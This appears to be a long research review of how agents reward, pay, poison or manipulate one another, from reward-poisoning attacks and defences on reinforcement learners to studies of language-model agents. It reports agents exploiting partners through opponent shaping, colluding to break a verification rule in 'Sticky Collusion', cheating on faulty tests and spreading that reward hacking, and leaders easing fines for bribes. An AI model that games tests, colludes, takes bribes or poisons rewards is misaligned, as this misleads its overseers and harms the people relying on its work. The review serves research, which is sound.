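The learners in these theorems choose among a few actions and keep accurate totals. In a thesis, Chelărescu studied the same problem in LIO agents, to which the theorems' guarantees don't apply, and asked whether letting a recipient refuse rewards would protect it. Yang and colleagues had suggested that an agent more intelligent than theirs might accept only some rewards, depending on how it judged the giver's behaviour. In an earlier review, *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), Chelărescu observed that accepting rewards from others means trusting their judgement, and that most experiments had used groups of nearly identical agents. An agent competing with the rest of the group could use rewards to deceive them.

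The thesis calculates its measure of exploitation separately for each episode t:

e_t = max(0, G_t(independent) − G_t(with incentives)).

Here G_t is the agent's total for the episode, including any payments it received.

The measure excludes episodes in which the agent gains, so adding it up over time can be misleading. For instance, if each round of the three-action free-fall contract counts as an episode, the measure is 1/6 for each of the 600 unpaid rounds and zero for each paid round. The total is 100, even though the recipient broke even. To find out whether accepting payments was worthwhile overall, an observer should take the difference between the totals for the whole period.

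In the Escape Room with the prize cut to 1.1, one LIO agent had kept pulling the lever without pay. Chelărescu therefore let each agent reject rewards alongside its ordinary action. The recipient didn't learn from a reward it rejected, but the giver still bore the cost. Chelărescu hoped givers would learn to offer at least what the recipient lost by cooperating.

Refusing rewards prevented exploitation but also ended cooperation. The giver never settled on an acceptable reward, and both agents eventually stood still and earned 0, as independent learners do. Chelărescu concludes that cooperation without exploitation is delicate, and that refusing rewards usually makes it fail.

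The modified game makes this test unusually hard. Pulling the lever costs 1 and the prize is 1.1, so only a reward between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off. In the original game the range is 1 to 10, which would give a learning payer far more room for error. The limit on rewards may also have contributed. LIO agents could send at most 2 in the Escape Room, and Chelărescu kept the original settings. If a recipient that is still exploring rejects half of what it receives, even the maximum reward is worth only 1 on average, which just covers the cost of pulling, so the recipient would have little reason to learn to pull. The thesis doesn't test these explanations or report how many runs lie behind each result.

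Ordinary reinforcement learning is also a poor way to learn when to refuse a reward. Within an episode, refusing only lowers the recipient's total. The benefit of avoiding a bad habit comes in later episodes, as does the payer's benefit from giving a reward. Chelărescu proposes giving the recipient the same foresight as a LIO payer. Before deciding whether to accept a reward, the recipient would work out how accepting it would change its own policy and how that change would affect its later earnings.

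In Cleanup, the payer lost. The agent that collected apples paid its partner so much for cleaning the river that it ended at −60, while the cleaner earned 100. Two independent learners would have earned about 5 each, so incentives raised the pair's total from about 10 to 40, but the payer's exploitation by Chelărescu's measure was 65. When the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. A right to refuse rewards would not have protected the payer, because it was the one sending them.

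### Binding offers and retaliation

Refusal works better when the recipient can judge an offer before doing the work. In the system of Tłuczek and colleagues, the principal offers a contract first, and a worker accepts only if at least one of its actions would be worthwhile under those terms. Because the worker decides on the current terms and not on its record of past ones, much of the risk of working unpaid is removed. Payments go only from the principal to the worker, so the principal cannot take back what it has paid. When a worker refuses, the principal loses the work but doesn't have to pay, whereas Chelărescu's givers paid for rewards that the recipients had thrown away. But someone has to enforce the contract, and the worker has to know its own costs well enough to recognise a bad offer.

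When nobody can enforce a contract, a recipient can retaliate. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that begin by cooperating, respond when a partner exploits them, and then try to return to cooperation. Their agents made no payments, but the same approach would suit a recipient whose payer has stopped paying. In the three-action example, a recipient that stopped work after its first unpaid success would lose a fraction of a unit on average, instead of 100. If it resumed work as soon as the payer resumed paying, the payer would gain almost nothing by stopping.

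A recipient has difficulty telling a broken promise from an accident. If it stops work after one missed payment, it will also punish a payer whose transfer was late. If it waits for ten missed payments, every payer can get ten successful tasks done for free. It can correct a mistaken punishment by forgiving the payer and resuming work, but a payer that knows this rule can get the same amount of free work each time it is forgiven.

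## How can outsiders forge rewards, and how can recipients game the payer?

An outsider who can alter the rewards a learner sees can steer it without paying it anything. Researchers call this reward poisoning. A recipient can manipulate a payer that is learning about it by acting as if it needs more than it does, so that the payer raises its offer. How well either method works depends largely on how the victim learns.

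### How large a forgery has to be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that sits between a learner and its environment and can add a number to each reward, up to a fixed limit. The attacker's target is a policy, or just a particular action in a few situations. It knows the environment, the learner's algorithm and the learner's current estimates. It tries to minimise the number of rounds in which those estimates still favour something other than the target. In most later work, the attacker instead tries to minimise the total amount by which it changes the rewards, since larger changes take more effort and are easier to detect.

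An attacker can sometimes forge rewards without breaking into a system. If a chatbot learns from its users' moods, a user can forge a negative reward by answering a friendly greeting with feigned anger. Zhang and colleagues mention the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

Suppose B in the Escape Room has only two actions, standing still for a reward of 0 and pulling the lever for −1, and an attacker wants it to pull. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, its best attack is to raise the reward for pulling and lower the one for standing still, each by Δ. This raises the reward for pulling by 2Δ relative to standing still, so the attack works if Δ is more than 0.5, half the original gap, and fails if Δ is less. If Δ is 0.6, for example, B sees −0.4 for pulling and −0.6 for standing still.

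When actions also affect later rewards, the limits are less sharp. For a single target situation in which the best action is worth g more than the target action in the long run, Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack

- fails if Δ is less than (1 − γ)g/2, and
- can succeed if Δ is more than (1 + γ)g/2,

where γ is the weight on the next step's rewards. With γ at 0.9, these limits are 0.05g and 0.95g, and the theorems leave everything in between open. The lower limit is so low because small forgeries in later steps can add up. The results suggest a simple precaution, which is to design rewards so that good actions are clearly better than bad ones.

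An adaptive attacker, which watches the learner and adjusts the forged rewards, can also work much faster than one that follows a fixed rule. With a fixed rule, the attacker may have to wait for random exploration to bring the learner to the right situation, which can take time exponential in the number of situations. An adaptive attacker first uses temporary rewards to lead the learner there. If it wants to change behaviour in only a few situations and can alter the rewards by a large enough amount, the time it needs grows only polynomially with the number of situations.

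With Δ at 0.6, the attacker has to alter B's reward by 0.6 in every round, a total of 600 over 1,000 rounds. It can forge less by leaving the reward for pulling at −1 and reporting −1.1 for standing still. It then only has to forge a reward when B stands still, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. If B stands still in 50 of the 1,000 rounds, the total is 55. B loses 1 each time it pulls, but according to its records, pulling is the best it can do.

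### Forging the rewards of several learners

An attacker that treats each learner separately can waste effort. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered learners that train on a fixed record of past play, which the attacker edits beforehand. Their example has two learners with two actions each (the first learner's reward, then the second's):

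| | Second learner plays 1 | Second learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First learner plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **First learner plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play action 1. It doesn't need to change any rewards, because action 1 already earns each learner 1 more than action 2, whatever the other does. Action 1 earns 3 when the other learner also plays it and 1 otherwise, while action 2 earns 2 or 0 in the same cases. But an attacker that looks at each learner separately can miss this. Suppose that in a record of 100 rounds, both learners played action 1 in 10 rounds, both played action 2 in another 10, and each of the two mixed combinations came up 40 times. Action 1 then averages 1.4 for each learner and action 2 averages 1.6. To reverse this, the attacker would have to change each learner's rewards by a little over 10 in total. It would gain nothing by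 doing so, because the learners can see each other's actions in the record and would have chosen action 1 anyway.

The method of Wu and colleagues edits the rewards in the record so that each learner's target action is better by a small margin against every combination of the others' actions. Any learner that avoids dominated actions will then adopt its target action, even if it sees only its own rewards. The attacker can find the smallest sufficient edits by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Even these edits can be extensive. With ten learners and two actions each, every learner faces 512 combinations of the others' actions, and in the worst case the attacker has to alter rewards for all of them. The record also has to include every joint action at least once, or the attacker cannot force some learners to adopt their target actions.

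When the learners are still playing, the attacker has to forge rewards as they arrive. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) looks for attacks in which both the total forging and the number of times the learners depart from the target become negligible relative to the length of play. Such an attack always exists if forged rewards can be any size, but rewards outside the normal range are easy to spot. If average rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, as they were before the attack, there are games in which no attack through rewards alone meets both conditions.

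The reason is that a cheap attack has to leave the target behaviour's own rewards alone, since the learners will be earning them in nearly every round. If the target behaviour earns a learner 0, no reward within the range can make the alternatives look worse. If it earns 0.4 in a one-step game, the attacker can report 0.3 to any learner that departs from it. The total forging is then at most

m²R/η,

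where m is the number of learners, R is a limit on the regret each would have without an attack, and η is the margin, here 0.1. Games with more steps need more room below the target's reward, because a learner might accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

An attacker that can also override actions has a much easier task. Whenever a learner departs from the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Liu and Lai show that this works without prior knowledge of the game or the learners' algorithms, as long as the attacker knows its target and the target gives every learner a reward above 0.

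### When poisoning is cheap

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear decision problems, in which rewards and the probability of each next situation are weighted sums of features of the current situation and action.

A simple case shows why some of these problems resist attack. Suppose a learner assumes that a job's reward is proportional to its size. The reward is 0.6 for a large job and 0.3 for a job half the size, and an attacker wants the learner to choose the small one. If the attacker forges a reward of 0.1 for the large job, the learner may switch to the small job for a while. But each genuine reward of 0.3 for the small job is evidence that the large job's reward is 0.6, and this evidence soon outweighs the few forged rewards. The attacker can keep the learner on the small job only by forging its reward too, round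 after round.

Now suppose the large job is also at night, and the learner allows for night work to be rewarded differently. It can then explain the forged 0.1 by concluding that night work lowers its reward by 0.5. The small job's unforged rewards don't contradict this, so the attack requires little forgery.

The general test is a search over alternative weights that leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and stay within a set size limit. The search is for the weights that make the target action better than every alternative by the largest margin, in every situation the target policy reaches. If this margin is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner with total forging that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the total forging needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with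 no special protection.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including one in which the attacker wanted a two-legged running robot to run backwards. The tasks were not linear, so they first trained a program to find a linear description of each, and the descriptions varied from run to run. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent. A prediction of failure is therefore useful but not a guarantee, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that it may not carry over from the linear description to the original task. The same task can be vulnerable under one description and robust under another, so a designer's choice of features affects security as well as performance.

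### Hedging against a forger

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured as a Euclidean distance, that puts its target policy ahead of every other policy by some chosen margin. Any policy that trails the apparent best one by exactly that margin is then suspicious, because the attacker may have pushed it down by an unknown amount.

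In the lever example, an attacker with a margin of 0.2 reports −0.4 for pulling and −0.6 for standing still. A defender that knows the margin can infer that the true rewards are

−0.4 − α for pulling and −0.6 + α for standing still,

for some α of zero or more. If B always pulls, its true reward could be arbitrarily low. If it stands still half the time, α cancels out and B averages −0.5 whatever the truth is. Standing still more often would lower the worst case, which is when α is zero and the rewards are genuine. B therefore does best to choose each action half the time. Its true average is −0.5, compared with −1 if it had believed the rewards and 0 if nobody had tampered with them.

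Hedging guarantees that B's true score is at least as high as its score under the forged rewards, which B can calculate. B may still do worse than it would have without the attack. Banihashem and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, hedging reduces the damage, by about half when actions don't affect which situations come next. When those conditions fail, a hedging agent can do worse than one that maximizes the forged rewards.

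The defence depends on guessing the attacker's margin, or at least an upper limit on it. If B expects a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3, B treats the rewards as genuine and always pulls. To use the larger margin, the attacker only has to change each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.6. B can protect itself by assuming a very large margin, but then it will also hedge when nobody has attacked. If −0.4 and −0.6 were the true rewards, hedging would lower B's reward by 0.1 a round. In two simulated navigation tasks, the defence clearly did better than no defence whenever its assumed margin was large enough. Random noise in the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the suspicious alternatives no longer trailed by exactly the same amount.

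### Forged rewards and open payments

Adding 1.1 to B's recorded reward for pulling the lever changes B's policy in the same way as an open payment of 1.1 from A. But B actually gains 0.1 by pulling the lever if the payment is real, and loses 1 if the reward is forged. A funds the honest payment, while the loss from the forgery falls on B's owner, who never agreed to it. An owner who knows about a payment can also refuse it or ask for more.

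A forger can lower rewards as well as raise them. In the lever example, lowering the reward for standing still meant the attack needed only small changes. A payer in the model of Kolumbus and colleagues can only add to what the recipient gets, so it has to keep paying for as long as it wants the behaviour. Wu and colleagues contrast their attacker with the outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work, who changes the game by promising payments. An attacker that edits a training record leaves the game unchanged, so a learner that continued training on genuine rewards could discover the mistake.

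The distinction is less clear for the reward channels in simulations. When the reward an agent sends isn't deducted from its own return, it is also just a number in the recipient's training signal. It differs from poisoning because the designers of both agents knew about the channel and chose to include it. Good intentions alone don't distinguish the two, since poisoning methods also have benevolent uses. Zhang and colleagues note that a teacher could use their method to speed up learning, and Wu and colleagues note that theirs could coordinate agents for the common good.

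A learner cannot tell genuine payments from forged ones by its rewards alone. With an honest payment of 1.1, pulling is worth only 0.1 more than standing still, and the defence of Banihashem and colleagues treats such a narrow lead as suspicious. With an assumed margin of 0.2, B would do the paid work only half the time. To avoid this, B's owner would need separate proof of which rewards are genuine payments, such as a record of the transfers.

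### Recipients that pretend to need more

A payer that learns what its recipients need gives them a reason to mislead it. Suppose A doesn't know that B loses 1 each time it pulls the lever. A offers 1.1 per pull, and raises the offer to 3 if B refuses for ten rounds. By holding out, B gives up 0.1 in each of those rounds and gains an extra 1.9 in every round afterwards.

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, ask when such pretence is worthwhile. They model a public authority that pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling instead of driving. The authority sorts people into a few known profiles and announces an incentive for each, offering more to people less inclined to cycle. It infers a person's profile from their past choices, so someone who already likes cycling can get a larger incentive by making the choices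 a reluctant cyclist would make.

Earlier studies usually assumed that the authority would accept a false profile at once, so pretending cost nothing. Here, the pretender has to give up some of the trips it would have preferred to make by bicycle, and the authority may take a long time to be convinced. The advantage of pretending in any round is the gain from higher offers minus this cost. Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain in round t is at most

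R√((t − 1)K/2).

R is the difference that the highest incentive, compared with the lowest, would make to the pretender's average benefit. K measures how clearly one choice can distinguish the pretender from its honest self, and is zero if the two behave identically. Because the gain can grow only gradually, pretending cannot be worthwhile while

t < 1 + (2/K)(c/R)²,

where c is the smallest cost of pretending for a round.

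If someone who would honestly cycle on 60 per cent of trips cycles on only 50 per cent, K is about 0.02. If c is half of R, the formula rules out any advantage for the first 25 rounds. If c is a tenth of R, it does so only for the first round, when the authority has no evidence yet anyway. The formula therefore guarantees only a delay before deception can become profitable. It also shows why uncertainty can help the payer. When profiles are hard to tell apart, personalisation is less accurate, but a pretender also needs longer to establish a false profile.

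In simulations based on travel choices in London, the incentives for the three profiles were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 a trip. Travellers who pretended to have a different profile lost more than they gained when the authority learned from their behaviour, but gained overall when it accepted the false profile immediately. The model covers people who choose one false profile and stick to it. A program could follow a more complicated plan that the proof doesn't cover, such as pretending early on and then gradually returning to its real preferences.

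### What pretending costs the payer

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) examines the payer's losses and allows more flexible deception. A leader and a follower meet repeatedly, and both have costs made up of squared differences. Only the follower knows a number, ζ, that affects both sides' costs. The leader forms an estimate of ζ, called z, from noisy observations of the follower's actions, and announces in advance how it will use z to respond to what the follower does.

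The follower would like the leader to get the number wrong. Its expected cost in each round, apart from a constant, is

Dm² + q(z − z*)²,

where m is how far it departs from the action that is best for it at that moment, and z* is the estimate it would like the leader to have. For one setting of the costs, D is about 1.44, q about 0.077 and z* three times the true number. A follower whose number is 1 would therefore like the leader to believe it is 3, but the further it pushes the estimate, the more it has to distort its own actions.

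Güçlü and colleagues put a limit, C, on the expected total of Dm² over T rounds, and compare the leader's costs with what they would have been if it had known the number. In the worst case, the best the leader can do is a total loss that grows in proportion to

max{log T, min(C, T)}.

If C is small, the leader loses about as much as it would from learning with noisy observations alone. When C is larger, the loss grows in proportion to C. If the follower can deceive the leader by a fixed amount in every round, the leader's average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

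A simple rule achieves this rate. The leader corrects each observation for the effect of its own earlier estimate, averages the results, and trims the average to fit the possible range. It doesn't need to know the limit on the follower's deception. Under this rule, with the costs above, the best constant departure for a follower whose number is 1 is an m of about 0.18. The leader's estimate then settles near 1.4 (if that is within the possible range), and the follower's cost falls from 0.31 to 0.25 a round.

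The proof that no rule can do better relies on imitation. If a leader could reliably distinguish two similar followers, one of them could profit by copying the other. Similarly, Araldo and colleagues' bound on the gain from pretending rises as profiles become easier to distinguish.

A small deception can help the leader if its learning rule is poor. In one example, the leader uses only the latest observation, and its estimate averages 0.462 when the true value is 1. A follower with a small deception budget raises that average to 0.476, and the leader's average loss falls by about 0.3 per cent. With a larger budget, the loss rises by almost 6 per cent. With other cost functions, even the smallest deception makes the leader worse off, so the example is a reason to improve the learning rule rather than to tolerate deception.

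### Paying for honest updates

Payments can also discourage false reports. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, consider participants who train a shared model without a central server. Each participant has private data and its own copy of the model. At each step, it mixes its copy with its neighbours' copies and adjusts the result using a gradient, the direction of change that best improves the model on that participant's data.

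A participant can exaggerate its gradient to pull the shared model towards its own data. Suppose five participants are estimating an average, and one has data centred on 10 while the other four have data centred on 0. Honest updates lead to 2. If the first participant multiplies its gradients by 6, the model settles at

(6 × 10 + 4 × 0)/(6 + 4) = 6.

Its own squared error falls from 64 to 16, while the average across the group doubles from 16 to 32.

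Chen and Wang have each pair of neighbours settle a payment after every step. Both calculate how sharply each one's parameters have just changed course:

‖newest parameters − 2 × previous parameters + the parameters before those‖².

The participant with the larger figure pays the other the difference between their figures, multiplied by a set rate. Suppose the model has one parameter, whose last three values were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 for one participant and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for its neighbour. Their figures are 0.09 and 0.01, so the first pays the neighbour 0.08 times the rate. Neither can lie about the amount, because they have already exchanged the parameters as part of training. All the money stays among the participants.

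If everyone else is honest, a participant who exaggerates its gradients or adds noise to them can gain at most a fixed total amount, ε, however long training lasts. Honesty is therefore at least close to the best choice. The shared model still converges to the correct solution if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has no misleading local minima. A smaller ε requires a higher payment rate, which could discourage some participants from joining. An honest participant with unusual data may also have to pay early in training, although expected payments between honest participants shrink to zero.

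In experiments with handwriting recognition and text prediction, Chen and Wang connected five participants in a ring and let two of them manipulate their gradients. Without payments, the manipulators gained more as they exaggerated further or added more noise. When the payment rate was high enough, honesty was their best choice. The guarantee covers only a participant that cheats alone and cares about its own net gain. A participant that wanted to sabotage the model could send very small updates and might even be paid by its neighbours for doing so.

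## How do language-model agents behave when they can pay or reward one another?

Language-model agents usually cooperate when a binding contract makes cooperation profitable, and some treat agents that bribe them more leniently. But few experiments have let them pay one another, and nobody seems to have published one in which an agent deliberately uses payments to train a language-model agent into a habit. The evidence about lasting effects comes from experiments without payments between agents, in which one model steers another through its own moves in a game, or an operator gives the rewards.

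### Contracts between language models

The broadest comparison is *CoopEval*, which tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other in four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0.
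- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower price, plus $2 for the cheaper seller and minus $2 for the dearer one, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, the first player has put $1 into the second player's business and can add $4. The business quadruples the money, and the second player either shares the proceeds equally or keeps them.

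In the contract condition, each agent first proposes a contract that sets what players will pay one another for particular actions. The agents then vote, each approving as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. The agents decide whether to accept the winning contract, then play the game once. The payments are part of the scoring, so an agent that has accepted can't refuse to pay. In the trust game, for example, the second player gains 10 by keeping the proceeds of a full investment. A contract that makes it pay the first player slightly more than 10 for keeping them makes sharing the better choice.

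The study also tested three other arrangements. Under repetition, the same agents play one another for many rounds. Under reputation, they meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. Under mediation, agents can hand their decision to a mediator, which follows a published plan and takes account of who else has done so. On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if all of them defect, and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

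| | Average score | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation (two versions)** | 0.227 and 0.321 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, each kind of arrangement can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in the first column mostly reflect how well the models used the arrangements. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts did best because they state the changed incentives outright, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's record. The models were fairly good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of their proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and only half to two-thirds of the proposals from each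 model except Claude would have worked.

The second column comes from a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn the most. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and those that earn more against the current mix become more common. With contracts, the population ends at nearly full cooperation, partly because weaker models lose most of their share. The result therefore doesn't show that weaker models would be safe in a mixed population. Individual agents also don't learn from the payments they get.

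The agents also divided the gains unevenly, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, Claude 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Full cooperation gives the highest total in all four games, so a model that averages more than 1 is taking some of what the others would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts were available. Every model still did better with contracts than with no mechanism, including GPT-4o, which had scored −0.132 without one. In that sense, none of them was exploited on average, though individual contracts may have been bad for one side.

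The study didn't set out to test whether strong agents can use contracts to exploit weaker ones. It also couldn't detect harm to third parties, because everyone affected by a contract was a player in the game. Tewolde, a co-author, lists both among questions for current work and proposes "mechanism cards" that would record such failures for each arrangement.

### Steering another model without paying it

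A language model can also change what another model learns by the moves it makes against it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small open model, to play repeated games. Each move was a single token, such as C for cooperate or D for defect.

One agent, an ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds to increase its own reward, treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The other agent, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all five. It could therefore learn to accept a lower reward in one episode if that changed its partner's behaviour in the next. The researchers call this method ShapeLLM.

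They tried it in five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do very badly if neither swerves. Stag Hunt works as described earlier. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation. The average rewards per round after training were:

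| | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus** | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first. It then cut back sharply, held steady for a while at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then cut back again. By the end it defected almost all the time while its partner still cooperated. The partner would have earned ten times as much if both had defected. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, the same method tripled both agents' rewards.

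An ordinary learner with a summary of past play didn't match the shaper's success, so the extra information doesn't explain it. Shapers also succeeded against partners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation. The partner also updated its parameters after every episode, which most deployed agents don't do.

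A payment channel might make this kind of steering easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can reward its partner only by cooperating, and it has to choose its move before it knows whether the partner has cooperated. With a payment channel, it could wait to see the partner's move and pay only for cooperation. This would have added little in this experiment, where the shaper was already getting nearly the maximum. It would matter more in a game like the one-sided Escape Room, where A has no other way to reward B. Nobody seems to have tried that game, or a free-fall contract, with language models.

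### When the reward stops

An agent with fixed parameters can also keep up a rewarded behaviour after the reward has ended. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. In each episode, both agents look for bugs in a piece of code, exchange evidence, and accept or reject each other's result. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the other's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

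The operator awards 10 points for each correct verdict on whether the work was right. Because the work is usually right, agents earn more by breaking the rule and accepting the work. The points come from the operator, so the agents aren't rewarding one another.

Once both agents in a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. There were 15 such histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule:

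| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reward stops without notice** | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reward stops and agents are told** | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| **Unexplained penalty of 10 points** | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| **Same penalty with an audit message** | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| **Reward stops and memory is wiped** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
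| **Never any reward** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents needed the reward to start breaking the rule but not to continue. The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct verdict, so when the partner's work was right, an agent got nothing whether it accepted or rejected. A larger penalty might have worked better. A message naming the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one on the other two models.

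Wiping the agents' memory ended the rule-breaking in every pair, but removing only part of it usually didn't. When their past chat was removed, GPT-6-Luna agents stopped completely, Gemini agents still broke the rule in 45 per cent of episodes, and DeepSeek agents carried on as before. In a small pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their latest episodes stopped once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. This resembles the earlier example of B, which kept pulling the lever until its unpaid pulls had brought the average in its memory down to zero.

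Cahyono also took the agents' histories from before they had begun accepting together, when most of their verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Almost all of the agents accepted at once, so simple repetition of earlier verdicts doesn't explain the results of the main experiment. There, the agents seem to have learned that a summary was good enough evidence, and they went on believing it after the reward ended.

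Replacing one member of a pair helped only while the reward was off. In that condition the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, joint rule-breaking returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Apart from wiping memory, the most reliable remedy was to remove the cause by letting agents send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

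These results suggest that paying a language-model agent for a while could keep it compliant for some time after the payments stop. But these agents lost nothing by accepting a summary, whereas B loses 1 every time it pulls the lever unpaid. An agent that can see such a loss might stop much sooner. Cahyono also used only pairs that had started breaking the rule within ten episodes, so the percentages may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

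### Cheating that spreads without payment

Agents can pick up bad behaviour even if nobody rewards them for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, and code could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

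No agent paid another in these experiments. Seeing the cheat gave agents a working method, and they seem to have taken the "accepted" label as permission. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The label can matter even when there is no cheat to copy. Among single agents told only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such statement.

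Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

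The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar split in a randomised test of messages from a peer. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did. Across all models, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated with a silent peer, 66.2 per cent after a message from a cheating peer, and 55.7 per cent after one from an honest peer. These small differences come from the few models that could be swayed. Among DeepSeek agents, 78.3 per cent cheated with a silent peer, 98.3 per cent after the cheating peer's message, and 45.0 per cent after the honest peer's.

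These findings complicate any test of payment, because an agent that receives a bribe also learns what the payer wants, and perhaps that someone approves of it. If the agent then breaks a rule, the request alone might have been enough. To measure the effect of the payment, an experiment needs a second group of agents that get the same request but no payment. The findings also suggest that a payer who corrupts one member of a team could influence the others without paying them, if they can see that member's work.

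### Agents that offer and take bribes

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) is the most direct test of bribery. They ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds, each with five agents all using the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each round, every agent gets 10 points and decides how much to put into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the condition, and divided equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each agent earns most by contributing nothing. One agent, the leader, can fine the others to discourage them from holding back points.

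In some games, the agents could also offer one another points and attach a private note. The leader could accept a bribe from a member and still fine that member.

Leaders fined members who contributed nothing much less if those members had offered payment. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders instructed only to maximise their own earnings fined these members an average of 7.7 points if they had offered no payment, and 1.8 if they had. Leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines overall, but still averaged 2.3 points without an offer of payment and 0.7 with one.

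Members responded to how the leader treated them. In games with hidden payments, members who had made an offer and escaped a fine kept contributing nothing and paying the leader in 75 to 83 per cent of cases. When leaders declined offers, members raised their next contribution by an average of 1.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the leader's instructions.

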